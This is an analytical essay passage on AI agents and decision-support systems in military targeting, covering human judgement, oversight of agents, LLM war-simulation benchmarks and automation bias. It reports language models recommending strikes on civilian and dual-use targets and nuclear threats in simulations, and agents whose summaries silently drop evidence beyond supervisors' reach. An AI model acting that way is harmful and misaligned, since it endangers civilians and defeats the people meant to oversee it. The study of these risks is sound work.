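2. These steps largely determine which target a force strikes and why.
3. Human judgement over lethal force must figure in the explanation and justification of the outcome.
4. So the use of such agents for these tasks in lethal operations is incompatible with the required human judgement.

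Davidovic uses "initiative" to mean that an agent can send another drone for a closer look, or accept a lower level of confidence, without going back to a person. The agent also determines when to consult a person. Interpretation includes reconciling conflicting reports about the size of a convoy. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might divide that goal into reconnaissance, identifying threats and intercepting them, then reorder these tasks when a new aircraft appears. Its memory might lead it to raise an area's threat level because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush.

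In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent in plain language that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and it names a truck, giving a probability and its reasons. Older software could hardly have done this, because somebody would have had to program the goal in advance.

Suppose soldiers then fire on the other trucks and kill the hostage, who was in one of them. The commander set the goal and gave the order. But the agent, rather than any person, chose clothing as the clue, chose which cameras to rely on and decided how much blue was enough. Investigators trying to explain the hostage's death would look at those choices first.

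A human analyst could have made the same choices and the same mistake. Commanders have always relied on staff to show initiative and interpret reports, and mission command encourages this. But Davidovic's third premise requires human judgement, though not necessarily the commander's. If an analyst had picked out the blue cloth, the inquiry could have asked her why. With the agent, nobody exercised judgement at that step, and it's hard to see how a careful commander could make up for this afterwards.

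The argument may exclude more than Davidovic intends. Conventional software also affects which targets a force strikes, for example when a radar discards weak echoes. She could reply that an engineer chose the radar's threshold, so a person's judgement still helps explain the result. That reply works less well for a trained vision model that labels a warehouse as a missile store, because its developers may not know why it did so. Yet she thinks human judgement can reduce the risks of object recognition, presumably because a person can look at the picture and disagree. If so, her argument should depend on whether a person can check the evidence, and some agents may allow that.

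### Where else might human judgement come in?

Developers and testers exercise judgement before anyone uses an agent, and international talks on autonomous weapons already count some of this as human control. Davidovic argues that such judgement can be too far removed from an outcome to explain it. When an agent sets its own sub-goals and revises them using information it has stored, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's may explain what it does.

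Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, partly support Davidovic. An agent that accumulates memory can behave differently from the one that passed the tests, although its software hasn't changed and nothing prompts a new test. But they think testers can support narrower claims, for instance that an agent is dependable in one limited role under stated conditions. Her reply would be weaker against an agent that only compares ships' movements with port schedules and starts each day with an empty memory.

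She takes supervision more seriously because she accepts that true oversight would satisfy some of those who want human judgement, but she doubts whether people could provide it. An agent processes so much so quickly that another AI tool would have to watch it, and the person would then be judging whether the tools work rather than the target. Even with enough time, a supervisor might not be able to tell why the agent acted as it did. Richard and colleagues point out that when an agent reorders its priorities, the change looks the same from outside whether it followed new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

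Supervisors can learn something without following every step, though. Suppose an agent leaves important evidence out of 5% of its summaries, and each week analysts rebuild 60 randomly chosen summaries from the original reports. They would find three bad ones on average, with about a 5% chance of finding none (0.95⁶⁰). They would soon know that the system had a problem and could withdraw it. But they would learn nothing about the summaries they didn't rebuild, and a strike might depend on one of those. This supervision is worthwhile, but Davidovic is right that supervisors are judging the system and not the target.

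Stanley's assurance appears to rest on the person who makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder, and that the suspect owns the same type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out the suspect's alibi, which a video supports, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. We would explain the mistake mainly by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

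The comparison shows how much depends on whoever selects the evidence, but the prosecutor's judgement still matters. Any prosecutor knows to ask about an alibi. If she asked and the officer lied, we would excuse her, as we excuse the nurse with the mislabelled vial. If she never asked, her failure to ask is also part of the explanation.

The same applies to the commander looking for the hostage. If she opens the three camera images and judges the colour for herself, her judgement helps to explain what happens next. She will still miss a fourth image, of a blue tarpaulin on another truck, if the agent discarded it and she has no way to search for it. A final decision can therefore contribute something if the commander can inspect the evidence the agent cites and look for evidence it left out. If she sees only the summary, Davidovic's description of the sign-off as "little more than window-dressing"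 seems fair.

Davidovic doesn't expect governments to ban these agents. She wants them to stop relying on human judgement as the main safeguard in tasks where it can't be effective, and to put more work into testing, oversight and restrictions that no language model interprets.

### Asking questions in plain language

Some of the features that worry Davidovic could also help a commander, who can't question a symbol on a map. By Captain Rogers's account, when he asked aboard the Vincennes what track 4474 was doing, a keypad returned the figures for the wrong aircraft. A system that accepted questions in plain language could have reported that 4474 was now a US Navy aircraft about 110 miles away, and that the contact approaching the ship was 4131 and climbing. At Minab, an officer could have asked such a system when anyone last confirmed that the building was military, without knowing which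 database to search.

Plain language may also suit commanders better when they give orders. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that directs groups of autonomous vehicles. Davidovic quotes its request for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus. Commanders who write sentences aren't limited to the options a menu's designer foresaw, and they can include the reason for an order and when to abandon it. But the agent then has to turn the sentence into steps, so a misreading that used to occur between people can now occur between a person and a machine.

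Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *LLM4Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, but the test was small and unrelated to war. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which people who received explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. Both results are plausible, because a clear explanation helps people use a good answer but also makes a bad one more convincing.

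Agents may also speed up planning. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), planning teams that used them analysed a mission 36% faster than control groups, with equal or better results. The figure comes from publicity for an eBook by Scale AI, a company that builds planning agents for the Pentagon, and the organisation that ran the tests isn't named.

The case for dialogue is strongest when the answers lead back to the evidence. If an officer asks whether the lorries really carried rockets, the film and the intercepted message would help her much more than a second fluent paragraph. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) would require AI agents in the Brazilian armed forces to give a justification traceable to its sources with each recommendation. A person would have to approve any recommendation that affected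 weapons. They propose measuring how many recommendations have a complete chain of evidence and how often people override them. They haven't built a prototype, so nobody knows how the design would perform on these measures.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) is also optimistic that armed forces can measure human control over agents and restore it when it fails. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives less weight to explanations and more to familiarity, the sense of a system's reliability that an operator gains by working with it in many situations.

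### Language models in simulated wars

Most experiments on what language models recommend in war have left out the commander. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulates a 14-turn air war between six imaginary countries, with the same model making every country's decisions. Each country picks three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions are strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as ports and power stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

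| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two in three | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one in three | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one in six | 14.8 |

All three models mostly avoided strikes on civilian targets. Six countries each picking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and if they had picked at random, 42 of these would have been such strikes. But attacks directed at civilian objects are illegal, so the acceptable number is zero. Drinkall also gave each type of civilian or dual-use strike a harm score based on casualties in three real attacks. The scores ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

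Drinkall acknowledges that a list of actions that is half strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he has no human players for comparison. The simulated targets were also accurately labeled, so an officer who read a recommendation to strike a hospital could refuse it. She would be much more likely to approve a strike on a school if the summary described it as a headquarters.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing interpretation. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave legally compliant recommendations at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%. Most violations occurred because the model hadn't recognised that a constraint applied. Writing out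 their reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the five models that could do so.

When the researchers then replaced 40% of the information with conflicting reports from sources that appeared credible, the quality of Claude's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 40% of the information lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. When the researchers removed even more information, the models often relied on simple figures such as troop numbers and didn't ask for clarification.

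This bears on Minab, where an old entry described a Guard facility but some analysts had noticed a school. A model that followed the entry would have produced a summary that showed no disagreement. The scores need some caution, however, because anyone given false reports will decide worse, and Li and colleagues report no scores for human officers for comparison. Language models also did the marking, using checklists written by military lawyers, and two of the three markers were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro themselves.

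A language model may also give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, asking each question five times, and collected about 380,000 responses. On questions about escalation in a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. An officer who asks once sees a single fluent, confident recommendation and has no reason to suspect that asking again might have produced a different one.

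Most of the nuclear options the models chose were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its responses on escalation. Models chose a threat or use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect states' real policies. Their benchmark has no human baseline either, so we don't know how consistent a group of generals would be.

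Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. There were few games, and the crises differed in other ways, so we can't be sure that the deadlines caused these differences. If they did, the way a staff officer describes the time available could change the advice a model gives her commander.

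The newest models in these four studies are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Li and colleagues tested in January and February 2026. No published study seems to have run comparable tests on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. These newer models may well do better, since the larger models in *WARBENCH* complied with the law far more often than the small ones. None of the four studies tested xAI's Grok, which Maven's users now work with. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version, so the systems commanders use need their own tests.

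## What erodes when operators rely on the system

Critics often say that decision-support systems erode the agency of the people who use them. They may mean that an operator stops being a moral agent in a decision, that she bears less responsibility for it, that she feels less responsible, or that she gradually loses her skill in moral judgement. Any one of these can happen without the other three, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the rest.

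### Four kinds of erosion

Hew's argument is about moral agency itself. Suppose an officer on a night shift decides to approve every proposal that has a green border. After an hour, she presses the key without taking in anything else on the screen. If she then approves a strike, she is following a rule about colours, so by Hew's standard she isn't a moral agent in that decision. She is still fully to blame for the strike, much as Aristotle's drunken offenders are for their crimes, because she chose this way of working while she was alert. She may well feel guilty, and her ability to judge right and wrong hasn't changed.

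An officer can also bear less responsibility while remaining a moral agent. Suppose her superiors give her ninety seconds to assess a target. She understands what the symbols stand for, checks what she can and makes a mistake. We would blame her less than if she'd had an hour, and blame her superiors more. But she made the decision herself, her ability to judge is intact, and she may feel as guilty as if nobody had rushed her.

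Another officer has the full hour, understands the target and is free to reject it. Afterwards he tells himself that the software chose it, and he feels less responsible than he is. He hasn't lost his skill in moral judgement, since he would see through the same excuse from a colleague.

That skill fades more slowly. An officer who has worked from ranked lists for five years may no longer think to ask who uses a road at the hour of a strike, though she did when she compiled target files herself. She still understands each proposal, knows the decision is hers and bears responsibility for it.

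Operators can also receive more blame than their responsibility warrants. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for cases in which operators are blamed for accidents they had only limited power to prevent. An operator in that position may bear little responsibility, but people can overlook this because her name is on the order.

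### Distance and the moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. Part of the distance comes from how the screen looks. She criticised a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because the dog made planning deaths feel like a game.

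People may also treat the computer as the one who decides. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it only as a tool for doctors to consult. She worried that because its recommendations were usually right, overworked staff would come to accept them by default and say that the computer had decided to switch off life support.

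This claim is mainly about how responsible people feel. A doctor who says the computer decided still made the decision herself, and she is as responsible for it as before. But the feeling matters, because someone who thinks a decision isn't hers may take less care over it. Cummings cites an experiment from 2000 in which flight simulator users who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer mistakes from relying on automation and performed better overall.

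Cummings's evidence on distance is older and less specific. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when they couldn't. Milgram's volunteers weren't using decision-support software, though, and commanders can be distant from their targets without it. A general who reads paper reports at a desk is also far from the people he orders others to attack.

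Royakkers and van Est went further in their paper on "cubicle warriors" and took the clean picture on the screen as a reason to doubt that remote operators are responsible at all. That doesn't follow if operators know the picture leaves out the suffering, because they can allow for what they don't see. Some remote operators also seem deeply affected by their decisions. The political theorist Elke Schwarz points to post-traumatic stress among drone operators as a sign that the technology may add to their psychological burden.

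### Limits on the operator and agency shared with machines

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz examines moral agency itself, not only feelings. Her argument covers systems such as Maven, in which a person still approves the attack. She takes three conditions for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza: a person must see herself as a moral agent, know enough to act as one, and reach her decision in a way that is her own. Schwarz argues that AI strains all three by limiting how operators think, what they can know and how much time they have.

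The limit on thinking comes from automatic reasoning, the fast kind people use for routine tasks. People reasoning this way fit fragments into a familiar story and overlook doubt and missing evidence. Schwarz argues that automatic reasoning often overrides slower deliberation when people work with computers, especially fast ones. She illustrates the limit on knowledge with a neural network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. The network classified the animals by their background, because the wolves in its training pictures were more often on snow. An operator who saw only the label "wolf" would not know that it depended on the snow. The US Army's ATLAS programme illustrates the limit on time. It aimed to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand.

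These limits reinforce each other, since an operator with less time deliberates less and is less likely to ask what a label depends on. But they come in degrees. A driver who brakes for a child is also reasoning automatically, and we still praise her. Schwarz gives good reasons to think that operators will often exercise their moral agency badly and that we should sometimes blame them less. Showing that an operator had no moral agency would take a more extreme case, such as the officer who looks only for green borders.

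Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, thinks agency arises from the interaction between people and machines, so it is a mistake to look for it in the operator alone. She places each way of working together on a spectrum between human and machine agency. Too much data and too little time shift the interaction towards machine agency. If it shifts far enough, she writes, moral agency may be "reduced or perhaps even lost".

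Bode draws on a very broad idea of agency, in which anything that takes part in a process can have some. A ship's chart has agency in this sense because it affects where the navigators steer, but nobody holds it morally responsible. More machine agency therefore doesn't have to mean less moral agency for people. It does reduce their moral agency when the machine's steps replace a judgement they would otherwise have made, but not when those steps give them more information to judge with.

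Bode's spectrum is more useful as a practical tool. She recommends that armed forces map how humans and machines share each task and decide where a shift towards the machine is acceptable. She suggests such a shift may cause fewer problems in processing data than in nominating targets. But the line between the two is hard to draw. In Davidovic's hostage example, the agent's choice of camera images was a step in processing data, and it largely determined which trucks the soldiers fired on.

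### Losing the habit of judgement

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that reliance on AI causes moral deskilling. They start from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well about it, also comes from practice. Officers who repeatedly defer to software are instead learning, through practice, to defer.

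Ringquist and Thompson accept that AI can make decisions more accurate and less biased. Their objection applies even to a system that is always right, and perhaps most strongly to such a system, because an officer who never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. They also think commanders will sometimes have to plan without AI, and will then need judgement they may not have practised.

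The argument that relying on software erodes operators' moral judgement is presented without data, and its strength depends on which work the software takes over. Generals have always left most analysis to their staffs, and few people would say this ruined their moral judgement. If software counts lorries so that an officer can spend longer considering who lives near the depot, she may get more practice at making moral judgements. The argument is much stronger against a system that presents a finished recommendation, because the officer then skips considering who lives nearby.

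### Fewer options, less responsibility

Researchers can measure how responsible people feel by asking them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people recruited online supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Each participant had the same number of selectable options throughout, and up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

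The AI never greyed out the correct action, but on the last flight every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on a seven-point scale.

People with one selectable action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. But felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options, so the software could cut the options from six to two without making people feel noticeably less responsible.

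The people in the one-option group could only accept the AI's choice or do nothing. They really did have less responsibility, so their feelings were roughly accurate and aren't clear evidence of a moral buffer. The other groups' feelings are harder to explain, because they felt more responsible for a crash that none of their options would have prevented. They couldn't have known that, but it shows that a choice on a screen can make someone feel responsible without giving her any power over the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices".

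The experiment provides less clear evidence on whether people shift responsibility onto the computer. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change with the number of options, but they report a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups in their results. Every group worked with an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have felt more responsible without one.

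The one-option group's situation was the closest to that of an officer who can only approve or reject a finished plan. Its members rejected the AI's choice in 22 of about 700 decisions (roughly 3%). This rate is a poor guide to how often officers would refuse a strike, because rejecting the AI's choice did nothing to save the drone, whereas refusing a strike may save lives. The participants also had little or no experience of flying drones, and nobody would die if they chose badly.

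### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Early experiments found a great deal of it. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated instructions, although other instruments contradicted them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examines decisions about simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its own answer, which contradicted theirs at random in half the trials. Participants could change their answer before deciding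 whether to fire a missile.

When the robot contradicted them, people reversed their decision to kill or spare in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory (135 participants) and 66.7% online (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and point out that the robot had told people it could make mistakes. But the participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and they could not look at the marked image again or find out who had been right in earlier trials. If I half-remember a symbol and a partner who seems competent remembers a different one, changing my answer isn't obviously foolish. An officer who can open the original image is in a better position. Holbrook and colleagues also say the task bears no resemblance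 to real military procedures.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested advice that people could sometimes check. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after the AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than bias.

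In the newest of these experiments, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared these future officers with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The rates of following wrong advice come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for people to check the advice themselves.

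| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI's advice when it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. They were also much better at the task. The civilians scored little better than chance during practice, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But the civilians took the survey three years earlier and came from nine countries, so we can't be sure that military training explains the difference.

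The adviser's reliability also mattered to the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often if it was described as extensively tested than if testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response is encouraging in light of Hew's concern about whether commanders can establish that their symbols are true, because it suggests that commanders will use information about reliability if they have it.

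Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice, in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure looks inflated, because they seem to have included trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four in nine of them, which makes roughly 524 trials, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues counted.

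Wrong advice misled far fewer people here than in the experiments with the robot. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Kahn and colleagues counted every trial with wrong advice, including trials where the person had already made the same mistake. Still, we would expect this gap if people resist bad advice better when they can check it.

None of these figures measures moral agency in Hew's sense, because a cadet may follow wrong advice after thinking hard about the aircraft, or reject it out of habit. Cadets also differ from serving officers, and these cadets were identifying pictures for a small amount of course credit, without a crew, a chain of command or enemy fire. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with mid-career officers and non-commissioned officers.

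### Taking moral advice

An aircraft's identity is a question of fact. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cadets would also take a machine's advice about what was right. For three months, 62 American cadets worked through command exercises with an adviser. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would result in four million deaths in total, while saving all of them would result in six million. The cadets could also choose one of three compromises in between.

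The cadets made a first choice, and the adviser then recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible. Of the 41 cadets advised by the robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a person. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again, and 16 of them returned to their first choice.

The robot influenced cadets about as much as the human adviser did, though the groups were small. No group answered the question again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had longer to think. Changing your mind after hearing a reason isn't a loss of agency, and we would worry about a commander who never did. It's more troubling that so many cadets changed their minds twice within minutes, but this happened with human advisers too.

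The cadets had worked with their advisers for three months, but the experiment doesn't test moral deskilling because Tossell and colleagues didn't measure the cadets' judgement at the start. To test it, researchers would have to compare officers' unaided decisions before and after a long period of using a system, and make the same comparison for officers who had worked without one.

### Would people decide better without the systems?

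Defenders of these systems can reply that people made terrible decisions under stress long before they had software. Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of people trusting a machine too little. The ship's Aegis system accurately recorded the airliner's climb. But the crew chose the labels, so Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

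Cummings instead blames the display, which didn't show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads during a battle. Both explanations can be true, since Rogers needed to rely more on the data and a better display would have made that easier.

Better information can also increase a commander's moral agency. Suppose an officer plans to shell a farmhouse because she thinks enemy soldiers are inside. If she can't check, she may kill a family without knowing they are there. If a drone shows her the family in the yard, she can choose to spare them, and she is fully responsible if she doesn't. Even Bode, who doubts that armed forces can simply combine the strengths of people and machines, grants that decision-support systems let people search far more data than they otherwise could.

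However, a system can make decisions more accurate without giving anyone more agency. In the drone experiment, only the people given a single option made significantly better decisions than the others, and they had the least say. Someone who cares only about avoiding crashes should prefer that design. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require human oversight at all when the person can neither improve the result nor fairly bear responsibility for it.

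Moral deskilling is harder to weigh against accuracy, because the result depends on both how many bad strikes the system proposes and how many of them the operator still catches. As an invented example, suppose an officer working alone wrongly approves 60 of every 1,000 strikes she considers. With a system that proposes only 20 bad strikes per 1,000, she at first catches 15 and approves 5. After years of relying on it, she catches only 5 and approves 15. That is three times as many as before, but still far fewer than the 60 she approved when working alone.

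If the enemy then jams the system, she may be so out of practice at judging for herself that she approves 120 bad strikes in every 1,000. On these figures, the system would have to be unavailable about 43% of the time before she did worse overall than if she had never used it. But an enemy would choose when to jam it, and might choose the week when she had the most decisions to make. Ringquist and Thompson recommend that staffs train both with and without AI. This would take time but might keep her unaided mistakes closer to 60 than to 120.

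## What makes human control meaningful, and who is responsible without it

An officer may approve every strike herself but no longer notice most of a decision-support system's bad proposals. Many people would deny that she has meaningful human control, but they disagree about what she lacks. The British campaign group Article 36 put the phrase forward in 2013 when arguing against a different kind of machine, weapons that would choose their own targets. UN talks on such weapons go back to a mandate from the same year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the phrase soon became common in those talks.

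*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes one explanation for the appeal of the phrase "meaningful human control": "control" is more precise than talk of a human "in the loop" and less passive than "judgment", while "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of the control. But nobody had worked out in detail what the phrase meant, so engineers and lawyers didn't know what to build or what to require.

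### Does the phrase apply to decision support?

With a decision-support system, a person already makes the decision, so the demand for human control may seem to be met. Extending that demand to anything that influences a decision could also make it absurdly broad, since even a weather forecast would then need special controls. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that a program that only shows commanders a shared picture of events may influence their decisions, but so may every piece of information they read.

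Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. A person may be able to affect one part of a process but not another part that matters more morally. She may have too little information or too few options, as when her whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even if her choice makes a real difference, she may not know what the system can and can't do. Their argument is about autonomous systems, but someone who approves recommendations can face all of these problems. It is therefore reasonable to extend the argument to software that recommends targets, though not to every program on a headquarters computer.

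### The wrong warehouse

An invented case helps compare the accounts. An officer's screen recommends a missile strike on warehouse 41 in a river port, which it labels a rocket store. The rockets are in warehouse 14, but a clerk swapped the digits two years ago. Warehouse 41 holds grain and has eight people on its night shift. The label comes from the clerk's record, which officers of her rank can't open. She knows a record exists, but nobody has told her how often such records are wrong. She spends ten minutes checking everything on her screen, finds nothing odd and approves the strike.

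Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. This officer did so. Another proposal is that armed forces can keep control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, which her staff may also have followed. Neither step would have saved the grain workers, so even if both are necessary for control, they are not sufficient.

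### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. Roughly, people control what they do if they decide in a way that is their own and that responds to reasons. They can have this control even when outside causes influence them, so handing part of a task to a machine doesn't automatically end anyone's responsibility. The machine's part has to meet two conditions, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing.

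Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The officer had a good reason not to kill grain workers, and the relevant fact was that they worked in warehouse 41. The software would have made the same recommendation if the building had been a clinic, so it fails the tracking condition, much as the soldier's falsified data feed failed Nozick's test.

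If we read the condition too strictly, a single wrong record would put any system outside human control. It is fairer to ask whether the whole arrangement, including the people who keep the records, would normally catch a mistake of this kind. Here, a typing error went uncorrected for two years and nobody between the clerk and the missile was in a position to notice it, so the arrangement fails this test too.

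Tracing requires a link from the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. This person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The officer knows she may be blamed, but she doesn't know enough about the records. An official who decided that approving officers couldn't open those records might meet both requirements.

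This result is useful because the official could have changed the screen and she couldn't. However, he may never have heard of warehouse 41, and a general who signs for an entire programme might also satisfy the condition. Davidovic's doubt about developers applies here, since a judgement can be too far from an outcome to explain it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary, so a system could meet them and still not be under meaningful control.

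### What is the control for?

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose matching the amount of control to the mission and giving the person three roles. She should be a fail-safe who stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, someone a court can hold accountable if the attack breaks the law, and a moral agent, so that no machine makes the decision to kill.

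The officer couldn't act as a fail-safe against this error because nothing she could see revealed it. Her name is in the log, which makes her easy to call to account, but whether she deserves punishment depends on what she could have known.

Her performance as a moral agent is harder to assess. She knew that the strike would probably kill whoever was guarding the rockets, and she judged that this was justified. She made no judgement about eight grain workers because she didn't know they were there. A person did decide to kill, as Amoroso and Tamburrini want, but she decided to kill soldiers, and the people who died were civilians. Hew would go further and say that whoever denied her any way to check the label had prevented her from acting as a moral agent.

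In a 2023 paper, Davidovic argued that people who call for meaningful human control often fail to say what purpose it serves. She distinguished five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent and the stability of institutions. These purposes can require quite different arrangements.

If the aim is safety, checking the port's records against recent photographs every month would probably help more than any officer's approval. If the software then did better without her, safety would be a reason to remove her. If the aim is responsibility, she needs access to the record, or at least an honest estimate of how often such records are wrong. Someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to decide who dies may value her approval even though it was mistaken. If the aim is democratic consent, legislators need to know how the armed forces choose and check their targets,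 and they can't learn that from her approval.

On this view, we can't say whether the officer was in control until we know what the control was meant to achieve. This is the most practical of the accounts because people can use it to identify what they need to change. It doesn't settle which purpose should take priority when two conflict, as safety and dignity do if the software is more accurate without her.

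### Whose will, and whose command?

Nathan Wood, lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. A guided missile extends its owner's will, because the owner chooses the target and the electronics only help the missile reach it. If a commander instead tells a system to select the best target, the system makes part of the choice for him. Wood also defends some weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

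The officer's case could fit either description. If she had already decided to destroy the rockets in the port and asked the software where they were, it was extending her will, though badly. If it proposed the warehouse unprompted and she agreed because she approves most proposals, she had offloaded much of the choice. The screen and the wrong record are the same in both cases, so the distinction is useful for questioning an officer about her decision but can't sort software into two types. A system that extends her will may still lead her to strike the wrong building.

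Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "command". They use Australian military doctrine, in which command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is the narrower matter of how subordinates carry out orders. They argue that as machines become more capable, asking for control assumes that people will manage every movement. Their model instead draws on mission command. The commander sets the acceptable risk and the limits, then monitors what happens.

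In the port case, this means looking at the orders the officer received from above. Her commander could have forbidden strikes on any building that nobody had photographed in the past month. That order would have saved the grain workers without anyone supervising the software step by step, and if he did not give it, he was responsible for the omission.

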